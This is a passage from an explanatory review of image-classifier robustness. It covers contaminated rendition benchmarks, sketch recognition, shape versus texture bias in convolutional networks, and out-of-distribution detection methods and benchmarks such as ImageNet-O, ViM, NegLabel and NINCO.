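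An image's category depends on how the categories are defined. Here, a realistic computer-generated image counts as natural, and a tattoo on a clearly visible arm counts as ambiguous. Hendrycks and colleagues collected tattoos deliberately, so the ambiguous images in ImageNet-R are not necessarily mistakes.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues also trained classifiers to sort whole datasets, which labelled 9.75 percent of ImageNet-R as natural, over four times the share found by hand. The hand count is probably more accurate, because a random sample of 1,000 would very rarely contain only 22 natural images if the true share were nearly 10 percent. The classifiers may have mistaken some ambiguous images for natural ones.

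A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. ResNet-50 was right on 36.1 percent of ImageNet-R. Suppose that 2.2 percent of the images are photographs and that the network gets 92.1 percent of those right, as it does with ordinary photographs. Its accuracy a on the remaining images then satisfies

0.022 × 92.1 + 0.978 × a = 36.1

which gives a ≈ 34.8 percent. With the classifiers' figure of 9.75 percent, it would be about 30 percent. Stray photographs may therefore have made ResNet-50 look somewhat better than it is, and the true gap between photographs and renditions is, if anything, wider than the published one.

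Mayilvahanan and colleagues produced cleaner test sets by keeping only images that their classifiers labelled with high confidence. This reduced ImageNet-R from 30,000 images to 15,847 and ImageNet-Sketch from 50,889 to 34,564. Most of the removed images were probably not contamination, because the same filter discarded about two-thirds of the quick drawings, and the hand count had found no photographs among those.

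Cleaning lowered accuracy most for a model that had seen hardly any renditions. The average accuracy of a CLIP model trained only on natural web images fell from 22.0 percent on the original rendition sets to 17.8 percent on the cleaned ones. For a CLIP model trained on an ordinary mixture of web images, it fell only from 40.7 to 39.6 percent. Stray photographs in the original sets would have this effect, because the first model does best on photographs. However, the filter may also have kept the most heavily stylised renditions, which would be harder for the first model even if the original sets had contained no photographs.

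ImageNet-1K isn't purely photographic either. Renditions make up an estimated 0.4 to 1.2 percent of its training set, or roughly 5,000 to 15,000 images, according to the same classifiers. Networks described as trained on photographs have therefore usually been trained on some renditions too.

### How recognition falls as drawings become more abstract

A sketch can be a careful drawing or a few hurried lines, and *SEA* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters. It used sketches from six classes that people had drawn within 4, 8, 16 or 32 seconds. A CLIP-type model gave each sketch a probability of belonging to the correct class, and GPT-4o checked which of the object's typical parts the sketch showed, such as a zebra's ears and stripes.

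| Time limit | Typical parts shown | Average probability of the correct class |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 seconds | 22% | 0.17 |
| 8 seconds | 31% | 0.37 |
| 16 seconds | 40% | 0.64 |
| 32 seconds | 45% | 0.75 |

These probabilities measure confidence, not accuracy. The count of parts is also approximate. When Park and colleagues checked GPT-4o against human annotators on another set of sketches, it was correct on 85.5 percent of the parts.

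More detail didn't always help. One hat drawn in 4 seconds got a probability of 0.99, while another drawn in 8 seconds got 0.14. One giraffe drawn in 8 seconds got 0.93, and another drawn in 16 seconds got 0.38. A hat is recognisable from its outline alone, so a few well-placed lines can be enough, and a badly placed line may hurt recognition more than a missing part.

How people collect sketches also has a large effect. The average probability of the correct class was 0.29 for drawings from *Quick, Draw!*, 0.62 for TU-Berlin, one of the sketch collections behind PACS, and 0.86 for CommonSketch, a new set by Park and colleagues. Their volunteers had 60 to 80 seconds per drawing and had to redraw any sketch if GPT-4o's caption didn't name the object. This reverses adversarial filtering by removing the sketches that a model fails to recognise, and it probably accounts for part of CommonSketch's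 high score.

Gupta, Karuppasamy and colleagues (2025) report in *O3SLM* that large vision-language models still had trouble understanding hand-drawn sketches. They think the main cause was the lack of a large training set that combines sketches, photographs and written instructions.

People also have trouble when a picture becomes abstract enough. In *An Exploratory Study on Abstract Images and Visual Representations Learned from Them* (2025), 12 people rated how confidently they could recognise the objects in pictures rebuilt from 30 to 1,000 simple shapes. Complex pictures needed many more shapes than simple ones before the ratings came close to those for the original images. The researchers left out pictures made from only 10 shapes because they considered these almost certainly unrecognisable. The ratings don't show how often people would have named the objects correctly.

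Park and colleagues found something similar with sketches of mosquitoes, which people rated poorly at all four time limits. In *Back To The Drawing Board* (2025), people matched sketches of whole scenes to photographs, and some sketches were too vague to match reliably. For others, most people chose the photograph that a model had ranked first instead of the official answer, which suggests that these sketches were poor likenesses of their subjects.

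## What do the failures show about the features models learn?

Networks trained on photographs recognise drawings far worse than people do. One explanation is that these networks classify mainly by texture, meaning surface patterns such as fur, whereas people classify mainly by shape. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested this idea in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (a CNN is a convolutional neural network).

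People and four networks recognised nearly all of 160 photographs of single objects on white backgrounds, in colour and in greyscale. When the objects were filled with black to make silhouettes, the networks' accuracy fell well below people's, and the gap was wider still for pictures reduced to their edges. This fits the explanation, but silhouettes look so unlike photographs that the networks might have failed for some other reason.

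### The cue-conflict test

The group therefore made pictures in which the shape and the texture come from different categories. They used 16 everyday categories, such as cat, bottle and truck. The shapes came from the 160 object photographs, and the textures came from 48 other images, such as a close-up of elephant skin or many bottles side by side. All four networks had classified every source image correctly.

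A style-transfer program then combined images of objects with images of textures. Each resulting picture had the layout of the object image and the surface statistics of the texture image, such as a cat with elephant skin. The group made five pictures for each pairing of the 16 shape categories with the 16 texture categories, 1,280 in total. In 80 of these the two categories were the same, which left 1,200 pictures with conflicting shape and texture.

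Ten people saw each picture for a fifth of a second, followed by a burst of visual noise, and had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The instructions told them that there was no right or wrong answer. The group then calculated

shape bias = shape answers ÷ (shape answers + texture answers)

| Viewer | Shape bias |
| --- | --- |
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
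| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

ResNet-50 labelled the cat with elephant skin "Indian elephant" with 63.9 percent confidence. Ten other people, told to ignore the shapes in the same pictures and name the textures, still showed a substantial shape bias.

The formula leaves out answers that match neither the shape nor the texture, and there can be many of them. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained their own ResNet-50, whose answer matched the shape in 11.7 percent of the pictures and the texture in 48.4 percent. Its shape bias was 11.7 ÷ 60.1 = 19.5 percent, but it gave some other answer on about two pictures in five.

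### Classifying from small patches

A network could only get away with ignoring overall shape if local detail were enough to classify most photographs. Brendel and Bethge (2019) showed that it is, in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*. They modified a ResNet-50 so that it computes its features separately for each small patch of the picture. The resulting network, called BagNet, scores every patch for every class and averages the scores:

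zₖ = average over all patches p of (wₖ · hₚ + bₖ)

Here hₚ is the list of features for patch p. Because the average doesn't depend on where the patches are, BagNet can't use the arrangement of an object's parts. For example, five separate wheels would count as stronger evidence for "bicycle" than a real bicycle with two.

BagNet reached a top-5 accuracy of 87.6 percent on ImageNet using patches of 33 by 33 pixels, each about 2 percent of the picture. An ordinary ResNet-50 reached 92.9 percent. With patches of 17 by 17 pixels, BagNet matched AlexNet.

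BagNet also makes it easy to see which patches matter. The strongest evidence for "tench", a large fish, was often fingers in front of a greenish background, because anglers like to hold up their catch for the camera. The network identified book jackets mainly by the text on them, so it also found evidence for "book jacket" in T-shirts and websites.

This shows that small patches are sufficient for ImageNet, but ordinary networks may also use other information. Brendel and Bethge compared BagNet with ordinary networks and found that VGG-16 was the most similar. When they masked several parts of a picture more than 30 pixels apart, VGG-16's score changed by about the sum of the changes from masking each part alone, as it would in BagNet. This was less true of deeper networks, so they make more use of how distant parts fit together.

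Brendel and Bethge argue that a network trained on photographs learns to recognize a cat by its fur and eyes, or a typewriter by its keys, so it will fail on cartoons that lack these details. Some of their examples, such as eyes, beaks and fingers, are small shapes rather than textures in the usual sense. That distinction became important in later work.

### Training on pictures without useful textures

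Geirhos and colleagues also changed the training data to see whether a network could learn to use shape. They repainted each ImageNet picture in the style of a painting picked at random from a collection of 79,434. In the new set, Stylized-ImageNet, the brushwork on a cat gives no clue that it is a cat.

A BagNet limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels had a top-5 accuracy of 70.0 percent on ImageNet but only 10.0 percent on Stylized-ImageNet, even when trained on Stylized-ImageNet. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet reached 79.0 percent on it. This training also raised the ResNet-50's shape bias on the cue-conflict test from 22 to 81 percent, even though a different style-transfer program had produced the test pictures.

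Training on restyled pictures helped with renditions but barely with hard photographs. If texture were the main reason natural images fool networks, it should have helped with both. Hendrycks and colleagues found that adding restyled pictures to the training set lowered a ResNet-50's error on ImageNet-R from 63.9 to 58.5 percent, while its error on ordinary photographs of the same classes rose from 7.9 to 8.9 percent. On ImageNet-A, restyled training raised accuracy by only 0.13 percentage points, or about ten of its 7,500 photographs.

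A larger gain was possible, since CutMix had added about 5 points. Most of ResNet-50's mistakes on hard photographs therefore seem to have little to do with texture, or at least this remedy for relying on texture does not correct them. There is stronger evidence that clutter and small objects cause them.

The gain on renditions is also weaker evidence than it looks, because part of it could come from familiarity with the style of paintings. Restyled training photographs resemble paintings, and ImageNet-R contains paintings. Familiarity is probably not the whole reason, since AugMix and DeepAugment also disrupt texture and lowered the error by about as much without using paintings. After training on restyled photographs, models still had an error rate almost 50 percentage points higher on renditions than on photographs.

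### Where the bias comes from

Hermann and colleagues tested whether the design of convolutional networks favours texture. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on pictures of a large letter made of small copies of another letter, such as an H made of S's. Both networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, so their design does not prevent them from learning shape.

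One cause of models' reliance on texture is that training usually uses random crops of photographs, which can cover as little as 8 percent of the original area. Such a crop may cut off most of a dog's outline but still show its fur. When Hermann and colleagues used only central crops, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5 to 28.4 percent, but its ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.6 to 70.7 percent.

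They then returned to random crops and added simple alterations to the training pictures, one after another. Each row of the table includes the alterations in the rows above it.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 19.5% | 76.6% | 22.4% |
| Colour distortion | 25.8% | 76.9% | 28.1% |
| Blur | 30.7% | 76.8% | 29.0% |
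| Noise | 36.1% | 75.9% | 29.8% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the picture | 48.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% |
| More frequent alterations | 55.2% | 72.0% | 30.4% |
| Longer training | 62.2% | 71.1% | 30.5% |

The last two networks classified the conflicting pictures by shape more often than by texture, even though neither was trained on restyled images. Hermann and colleagues conclude that the difference between people and networks may be due mainly to the data they learn from.

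Accuracy on sketches did not rise in proportion to shape bias, though. Colour distortion accounted for 5.7 of the 8.1 points gained. After the noise step, shape bias rose by another 26 points, but accuracy on sketches rose by less than one. Colour distortion may have helped mostly by making the network less dependent on colour, which the sketches lack.

Hermann and colleagues also checked whether the standard networks had information about shape that they were not using. They froze each network and trained a simple classifier on its hidden features to identify either the shape or the texture in pictures where the two conflicted. Using AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the classifier identified shape correctly 77.9 percent of the time and texture 65.6 percent. For ResNet-50, the figures were 66.2 and 80.9 percent. Guessing would be correct 6.25 percent of the time. Accuracy for shape fell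 in the layers closest to the output, so the networks extracted a good deal of information about shape but lost some of it before the final answer.

### Does shape bias predict accuracy on new images?

*Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) compared 48 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in training, so differences in design can't explain any pattern in the results. None of the networks had trained on any pictures from outside ImageNet.

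Networks with a higher shape bias did worse on ordinary ImageNet photographs, but Hermann and colleagues had found that among 16 networks of different designs, the more accurate ones had a higher shape bias. The two results are compatible, because a better design may extract more information about shape, even though training methods that raise a given design's shape bias tend to lower its accuracy.

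On ImageNet-A, only networks with a strong texture bias did noticeably better than the rest. Gavrikov and Keuper suggest that some reliance on texture may be necessary to classify these photographs. A strong texture bias isn't sufficient, because the network with the strongest one did much worse than the best network. The pattern could also arise because the best modern training recipes happen to produce texture-biased networks.

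For renditions, they averaged accuracy on ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and a restyled version of ImageNet. Among networks trained against pixel attacks, accuracy was highest when shape bias was around 50 percent and lower when it was above or below that. Among the other networks, those with a higher shape bias tended to be somewhat more accurate. The restyled set may account for part of this, since the pictures used to measure shape bias were also made with style transfer.

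Gavrikov and Keuper conclude that no single bias they measured explains how well a network generalises. They compared existing networks, so their study can't show the effect of changing shape bias alone.

### Problems with the test itself

Later work has questioned whether the cue-conflict test measures what it appears to. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the style-transfer program spreads the texture over the background as well as the object, so more of it is visible. The textures also contain colour and pieces of outline. The icons people clicked on were silhouettes, which might have biased them towards shape.

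Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, asked 88 people to identify the shapes and textures in pictures sampled from the cue-conflict test and from a new test. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when everyone agrees and 0 when agreement is no better than chance. Kappa was 0.73 for the shapes in the cue-conflict pictures but 0.29 for the textures. People may therefore have chosen the shape partly because they couldn't identify the texture. That would also explain why they found it hard to follow the instruction to name the texture.

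The shape-bias score for the same networks and pictures also depends on which answers are permitted. Across the ImageNet-trained convolutional networks that Kim and colleagues tested, the top answer out of all 1,000 classes matched the shape in 4 percent of the pictures and the texture in 21 percent. When they counted only the categories in the test, the figures were 20 and 30 percent. Applying the shape-bias formula to these averages gives 16 percent with all 1,000 classes and 40 percent with only the test categories.

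Kim and colleagues also object to the ratio, because a network that recognises 8 percent of shapes and 2 percent of textures has the same shape bias as one that recognises 80 percent and 20 percent. Their replacement, REFINED-BIAS, uses separate pictures for the two cues, with ten classes that people recognise by shape (such as "hourglass") and ten that they recognise by texture (such as "brain coral"). It scores each network separately on shape and texture, based on how high the network ranks the correct class among all 1,000. The same kind of networks correctly named 46 percent of these shapes and 63 percent of the textures, so they can use both cues. The comparison between the two figures depends on which classes the group chose.

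### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues dropped the conflict altogether. They took 800 ordinary photographs in 16 categories, weakened one cue at a time and measured

relative accuracy = accuracy with the cue weakened ÷ accuracy on the original photographs

They disrupted shape by cutting each photograph into a grid of tiles and shuffling them. A three-by-three grid disrupts the overall outline, and a six-by-six grid also breaks up smaller parts. They weakened texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly keeps edges. Twenty people took the same test, seeing each picture for 200 milliseconds.

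| Viewer | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Smoothed texture | Greyscale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |
| DeiT | 93.8% | 73.0% | 92.6% | 96.9% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |

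The standard ResNet-50 kept about 80 percent of its accuracy without fine texture but only 28 percent after the six-by-six shuffle. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mostly on local shape and are not inherently biased towards texture. Modern training greatly reduced the reliance on local shape in the same ResNet-50 design.

The comparison between cues is shaky because the changes did not remove equal amounts of each cue. By the group's measures, a similar smoothing filter left about half of the texture in a photograph, while the six-by-six shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. A stronger filter might have made texture look more important. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that shuffling also creates sharp false edges between tiles, which could themselves cause errors.

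Comparing how people and networks respond to the same change is safer. With smoothed images, people lost about 2 percent of their accuracy and the standard ResNet-50 lost about 20 percent, so that network depends on fine surface detail much more than people do.

These results are also more consistent with Brendel and Bethge's patch results than the two papers' titles suggest. A six-by-six grid cuts a photograph 224 pixels wide into tiles about 37 pixels wide, so nearly every 33-pixel patch would straddle a border between tiles. Shuffling the tiles would therefore probably damage the evidence BagNet uses too. A beak or an eye is local shape in Burgert and colleagues' terms and a local feature in Brendel and Bethge's. All of this work supports the claim that older networks depended on small details more than people do, but the evidence that those details are mainly textures is weaker.

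### Larger models and vision-language models

Earlier studies, including one of a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters, found that shape bias tends to rise with the amount of pretraining data. But Gavrikov and Keuper report that a ResNet-50 trained on 100 million additional unlabelled pictures generalised better overall than the ordinary version but had the same shape bias, 21 percent.

Burgert and colleagues found that CLIP came closest to people of all the models they tested on every kind of change except greyscale, where EfficientNet was marginally closer. They suggest that learning from captions encourages a model to use features that matter for meaning. CLIP also recognises renditions much better than networks trained only on ImageNet, but this may be because the web images it was trained on include many drawings and paintings, rather than because it uses shape more as people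 do.

*Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) applies the cue-conflict test to models that answer questions in words. It reports accuracy along with shape bias, because a model could reach a perfect shape bias by mislabelling every picture it would otherwise have classified by texture. Burgert and colleagues cite this work as evidence that vision-language models use shape in a more human-like way. A high shape bias alone doesn't show whether this improves their accuracy on renditions.

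### One mistake, several possible causes

Suppose a network labels a pencil drawing of an elephant "safety pin". The drawing has no skin texture, colour or savannah background, and its thin lines may resemble bent wire. Any of these could explain the mistake, and the wrong label alone can't show which.

Changing the picture can help identify which features cause a failure. Geirhos and colleagues' networks recognised nearly all the greyscale photographs, so a lack of colour is not enough by itself to cause such failures. Colour might still matter when texture is also missing, which would fit the benefit of colour distortion for sketches. Adding colour and texture to the same drawings, separately and together, could test this. For hard photographs, cropping to the object can also help identify the cause.

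Changing the training data shows whether a weakness can be reduced, but it usually alters several properties of the images at once. Restyling removes useful texture and adds brushstrokes and strange colours, so any of these changes could explain the 5.4-point fall in error on renditions. A cleaner experiment would compare training sets that differ in one property each, as Hermann and colleagues did with crops.

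### Is it a mistake to use such cues?

Geirhos and colleagues describe texture as a possible "shortcut" and ask why a network should learn much else if texture is sufficient. On this view, the network learned what its training rewarded. ImageNet contains many dog breeds with similar outlines, and a network that ignored the texture of their coats would be less accurate.

The same reasoning applies to the anglers' fingers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that fingers appear in 80 percent of tench photographs and 1 percent of all others, and that one photograph in 1,000 shows a tench. By Bayes' rule, seeing fingers multiplies the odds of "tench" by 80 and raises its probability from 0.1 percent to about 7.4 percent. A network that ignored the fingers would lose useful evidence. But in an underwater photograph, the absence of fingers divides the odds of "tench" by about five, even when the fish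 is in plain view.

Brendel and Bethge see this as a defect, because such a network has learned which things appear together without learning how the parts of an object relate. They would like researchers to design tasks that a network can't solve using local regularities alone.

The disagreement is largely about what the classifier is for. Fingers are a useful cue for sorting anglers' snapshots but a harmful one for counting fish in a river, and the training procedure has no information about which job the network will do. Texture is a less clear case. Fur is part of a cat, so it isn't a spurious cue like a hand, and relying on it is a problem only in drawings of cats.

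The training experiments suggest that reliance on texture comes more from the data and the task than from the network's design, since the same ResNet-50 learned to classify by shape once texture stopped being useful. The effect on accuracy for ordinary ImageNet photographs depends on the training method. Hermann and colleagues' most shape-biased network lost 5.5 points. Geirhos and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ordinary and restyled pictures together, then fine-tuned it on the ordinary ones, and its accuracy rose from 76.1 to 76.7 percent.

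## Why are classifiers confident about objects they were never taught?

Nearly all the photographs and drawings discussed so far show an object from a class the classifier was taught. Out-of-distribution detection is the task of distinguishing such images from ones that show none of those classes. Classifiers often fail at it when the unknown object resembles a known one.

### How an unknown object earns high confidence

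Softmax probabilities add up to 1, so any probability that one class loses goes to the others. Suppose a network has three classes (triceratops, alligator and lynx) and three features, which respond to scaly skin, a bulky body and horns. In the triceratops score, these features have weights of 2, 2 and 3. In the alligator score, scaly skin has a weight of 2. All the other weights, including those for lynx, are zero.

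| Image | Triceratops score | Alligator score | Lynx score | Confidence in "triceratops" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Triceratops | 7 | 2 | 0 | 99.2% |
| Tyrannosaurus | 4 | 2 | 0 | 86.7% |

The missing horns lower the Tyrannosaurus's "triceratops" score by three points, but no other class fits it better, so "triceratops" still gets most of the probability. An image with scores of 1, −1 and −3 would also get 86.7 percent, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Such low scores might mean that the image hardly resembles any class, but the confidence doesn't reflect this.

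Known objects can also get low confidence. Basart (2021), in *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks*, notes that ImageNet has many classes that look alike, so a network divides its probability among them. If two dog breeds both score 7 and everything else scores far lower, each breed gets about 50 percent, less than the Tyrannosaurus got. Basart suggests using the highest score, called the maximum logit, instead of the probability. It is 7 for the dog and 4 for the Tyrannosaurus.

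### Collecting ImageNet-O

Hendrycks and colleagues built ImageNet-O from the full ImageNet database (called ImageNet-21K or ImageNet-22K in papers). They removed the images belonging to ImageNet-1K, kept those that a ResNet-50 assigned to a known class with high confidence, and selected 2,000 clear images from these by hand. The known classes are 200 of ImageNet-1K's 1,000, but not the same 200 as in ImageNet-A. The unknown classes include "photosphere" (the visible surface of the sun) and "verdigris" (the green coating on weathered copper).

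Earlier tests used unknown images borrowed from other research. These included close-ups of textures, photographs of scenes, random noise and computer-generated blobs, which differ from ImageNet photographs in many ways besides their subject. A program could therefore identify some of them as unknown from local patterns of pixels, without recognising anything. ImageNet-O draws on the full ImageNet database, which was collected in the same way as ImageNet-1K, so its images differ from the known ones mainly in what they show.

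### Measuring detection against chance

A detection method gives each image an anomaly score, which should be higher for unknown objects. Hendrycks and colleagues used the negative of the network's confidence:

anomaly score = −(largest p)

A program can then flag every image whose anomaly score is above some threshold. Precision is the share of flagged images that are unknown, and recall is the share of unknown images that the program flags. Lowering the threshold raises recall but usually lowers precision. The area under the precision-recall curve, or AUPR, is the average precision as recall goes from 0 to 100 percent.

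The test mixes the 2,000 unknown images with the 10,000 validation photographs of the 200 known classes. Random anomaly scores would flag both kinds at the same rate, so at any threshold the expected precision is

2,000 ÷ (2,000 + 10,000) = 16.67%

The AUPR of random scores is therefore also about 16.67 percent, while a perfect method reaches 100 percent.

A method can also do worse than chance. If a network were more confident about every unknown image than about any known one, the program would flag all 10,000 known images before it reached the first unknown one. At recall r, precision would be 2,000r ÷ (10,000 + 2,000r), or r ÷ (5 + r), and the area under that curve is

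1 − 5 × ln(6/5) ≈ 8.8%

| Network | AUPR on ImageNet-O |
| --- | --- |
| AlexNet | 15.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 16.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 18.0% |
| ResNet-50, pretrained on full ImageNet | 21.9% |
| Res2Net-152 | 23.9% |
| DeiT-base | 24.8% |

None of these networks was used to select the images. ResNet-50's confidence scores about at chance here, and even DeiT-base's is only 8 points above chance.

Hendrycks and colleagues tried three alternatives to softmax confidence, and none helped much. The first adds a branch to the network that learns to estimate how confident the network should be, and it lowered AUPR to 14.3 percent. The second uses the maximum logit, which was slightly worse than softmax confidence across more than ten models. The third also trains the network to predict how far a picture has been rotated, and it left ResNet-50's AUPR at 16.2 percent.

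### Using the scores and features directly

Later work mostly reports two other measures, AUROC and FPR95. AUROC is the probability that a random unknown image gets a higher anomaly score than a random known one, so guessing gives 50 percent. FPR95 is the share of unknown images that a method accepts as known when its threshold is set to accept 95 percent of the known ones. Guessing gives 95 percent, and lower is better. Unlike AUPR, neither measure depends on the ratio of known to unknown images in the test.

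The energy score keeps the overall size of the class scores, which softmax discards:

energy score = ln(exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

Known images should score higher with the sign chosen here. The Tyrannosaurus gets 4.1, and the image with scores of 1, −1 and −3 gets 1.1, although softmax gave both the same confidence. The triceratops gets 7.0.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) argue in *ViM* that class scores leave out useful information. ResNet-50's final layer turns 2,048 features into 1,000 scores, so the features can change in at least 1,048 independent directions without affecting any score. An unknown object's features may be unusual only in those directions.

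Their method, also called ViM, first runs training images through the network and finds the directions in which the features vary most. For a network with 2,048 features, it keeps 1,000 directions. It then measures the length r of the part of a new image's features that lies outside them. Ordinary images should have a small r. A constant α rescales r so that, over the training images, the average of αr equals the average highest class score. Finally, ViM treats αr as the score of one extra class and applies softmax:

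ViM = exp(αr) ÷ (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ) + exp(αr))

This adds the missing "none of these" option without retraining the network. If αr is 5 for the Tyrannosaurus, ViM assigns the extra class a probability of 148.4 ÷ (63.0 + 148.4) = 70 percent. If αr is 3 for the triceratops, the extra class gets only 1.8 percent.

Wang and colleagues compared ViM with older methods on six networks. One of the older methods, Mahalanobis distance, measures how far an image's features are from the nearest class average, allowing for how the features usually vary. The table gives the ImageNet-O results for two of the networks: BiT, a type of ResNet trained on ImageNet-1K, and a vision transformer (ViT) pretrained on full ImageNet.

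| Method | AUROC, BiT | FPR95, BiT | AUROC, ViT | FPR95, ViT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax confidence | 57.12% | 96.85% | 81.86% | 64.85% |
| Maximum logit | 63.01% | 96.85% | 89.85% | 44.15% |
| Energy | 63.59% | 96.40% | 90.46% | 41.30% |
| Mahalanobis | 80.37% | 70.05% | 92.81% | 36.95% |
| ViM | 83.87% | 61.50% | 92.55% | 36.75% |

With BiT, only the methods that use the features do much better than guessing. With the ViT, every method improves and the gaps between them narrow. The two networks differ in both design and pretraining, so the table can't show which matters more.

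### Detection by comparing names

CLIP compares an image with written names, which allows a different approach. The simplest version, maximum concept matching, applies softmax to the similarities with the known class names and takes the largest probability. It has the same weakness as ordinary softmax confidence. A method called NegLabel adds names of things that are not on the list. With a(name) = exp(100 × similarity between image and name), it computes

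known share = sum of a over known names ÷ sum of a over known and added names

and flags images with a low known share.

Suppose a picture of a Tyrannosaurus has a similarity of 0.27 to "triceratops" and 0.20 to "alligator", the only two known names. Maximum concept matching gives "triceratops" 99.9 percent. If the added names include "Tyrannosaurus", with a similarity of 0.30, the combined share of the two known names falls to 4.7 percent.

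The method depends on having the right names. NegLabel takes its names from WordNet, preferring those least similar to the known classes. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, also asked a GPT model to list 20 close relatives of each known class. They tested eight models of the CLIP type on ImageNet-O:

| Names available to the model | Average FPR95 |
| --- | --- |
| Known classes only | 60.8% |
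| With WordNet names | 57.6% |
| With GPT's close relatives | 53.4% |
| With both | 47.6% |
| With the true names of the unknown objects | 19.0% |

The method in the last row can't be used in practice, because nobody would know the true names in advance. Its result suggests that the models can recognise most of these objects and that the main difficulty is choosing what to compare them with.

### Is ImageNet-O a fair test?

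Hendrycks and colleagues chose the ImageNet-O images because a ResNet-50 was confident about them, so the test is hardest for methods that use softmax confidence. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) therefore describes comparisons based on ImageNet-O as biased.

Wang and colleagues' results partly support this. With BiT, the length r alone beat softmax confidence by 24 points of AUROC on ImageNet-O but trailed it by 11 points on photographs of unknown plants, which nobody had selected for high confidence. However, r also beat it by 18 points on textures, which nobody had selected for high confidence either, so feature-based methods have some advantages that selection doesn't explain. ImageNet-O is good evidence that confidence can fail on clear photographs, but it exaggerates how much better the other methods are.

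Some of the supposedly unknown images also show known objects. For *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) inspected 400 random images from ImageNet-O and found an object from ImageNet-1K in 20.2 percent of those they could judge. Some classes overlap by definition, such as "pickle" and "cucumber" or "analytical balance" and "scale". Other images happen to include a known object. Bitterwolf and colleagues looked for all 1,000 classes, so the share may be lower for the 200 classes in the original test.

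Better models can score worse on test images that are meant to be unknown but contain a familiar object, because they are more likely to recognise it. In one photograph from the test sets that Bitterwolf and colleagues examined, a flying fox hangs in front of some oranges. A ViT confidently recognised the oranges, and the test counted this as a mistake because the image was supposed to contain only unknown objects. A ResNet-50 guessed "squirrel monkey" with low confidence and got credit for detecting an unknown object.

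Rozumnyi and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of the effect. EVA-02, a vision transformer pretrained partly on full ImageNet, had an FPR95 of 18.0 percent on all of ImageNet-O and 12.3 percent on a cleaned sample of 309 images. If 20.2 percent of the images contain known objects, the share a of those that EVA-02 accepted satisfies

0.798 × 12.3 + 0.202 × a = 18.0

which gives a ≈ 41 percent. Images with known objects would then account for nearly half of EVA-02's apparent errors.

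Pretraining on full ImageNet raises another problem, because that dataset includes labelled examples of the unknown classes. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that this makes the test trivial, although their own pretrained ResNet-50 reached an AUPR of only 21.9 percent after fine-tuning on ImageNet-1K. Bitterwolf and colleagues found no substantial difference between how much such pretraining helps with unknown classes it had covered and with those it had not, so the benefit may come mostly from better features in general. They used their own test set, though, whereas every class in ImageNet-O comes from full ImageNet.

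### NINCO and OpenOOD

That test set, NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), has 5,879 images in 64 classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues chose classes they expected to be difficult, mostly animal and plant species. They inspected every image themselves, with a network's five most likely known classes shown beside it as a reminder. They removed an image if any known object was even partly visible, or if they couldn't decide.

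On NINCO, many methods failed to beat softmax confidence consistently. The best combination was Mahalanobis distance with a ViT pretrained on full ImageNet, but it did very badly on some classes:

| Unknown class | Usual wrong answer | Share accepted as known |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Galápagos fur seal | sea lion | 98% |
| Cat-faced spider | barn spider | 91% |
| Donut | bagel | 84% |
| Chicken quesadilla | burrito | 73% |
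| Spaghetti bolognese | carbonara | 69% |

Most people would also struggle with the seal and the spider, but they can easily tell a donut from a bagel. Even the seal photographs contain enough information to identify the animal, since a ViT trained on all the classes in full ImageNet identified 92 percent of them as fur seals.

The feature-based methods also have weaknesses. Bitterwolf and colleagues also tested simple artificial images, including plain black ones, which a broken or covered camera might produce. With a ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, ViM and Mahalanobis distance accepted every black image as known, while softmax confidence rejected them all.

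OpenOOD is a shared set of tests and software for comparing detection methods. Zhang and colleagues left ImageNet-O out and divided the other test sets by how difficult they proved. The harder, "near" group contains NINCO and SSB-hard, a set of 49,000 images from full ImageNet. The easier, "far" group contains iNaturalist species, textures and a varied set of web photographs. Here are some of their results for a ResNet-50:

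| Method | AUROC, near group | AUROC, far group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax confidence | 76.02% | 85.23% |
| Energy | 75.89% | 89.47% |
| ViM | 72.08% | 92.68% |
| ASH | 78.17% | 95.74% |

ASH discards many of the values in a late layer and simplifies the rest. It improves on softmax confidence by more than 10 points in the far group but only 2 in the near group. ViM, which had outperformed softmax confidence by 27 points on ImageNet-O with BiT, is 4 points worse than it in the near group. Zhang and colleagues tested nearly 40 methods, and none was best in every test.

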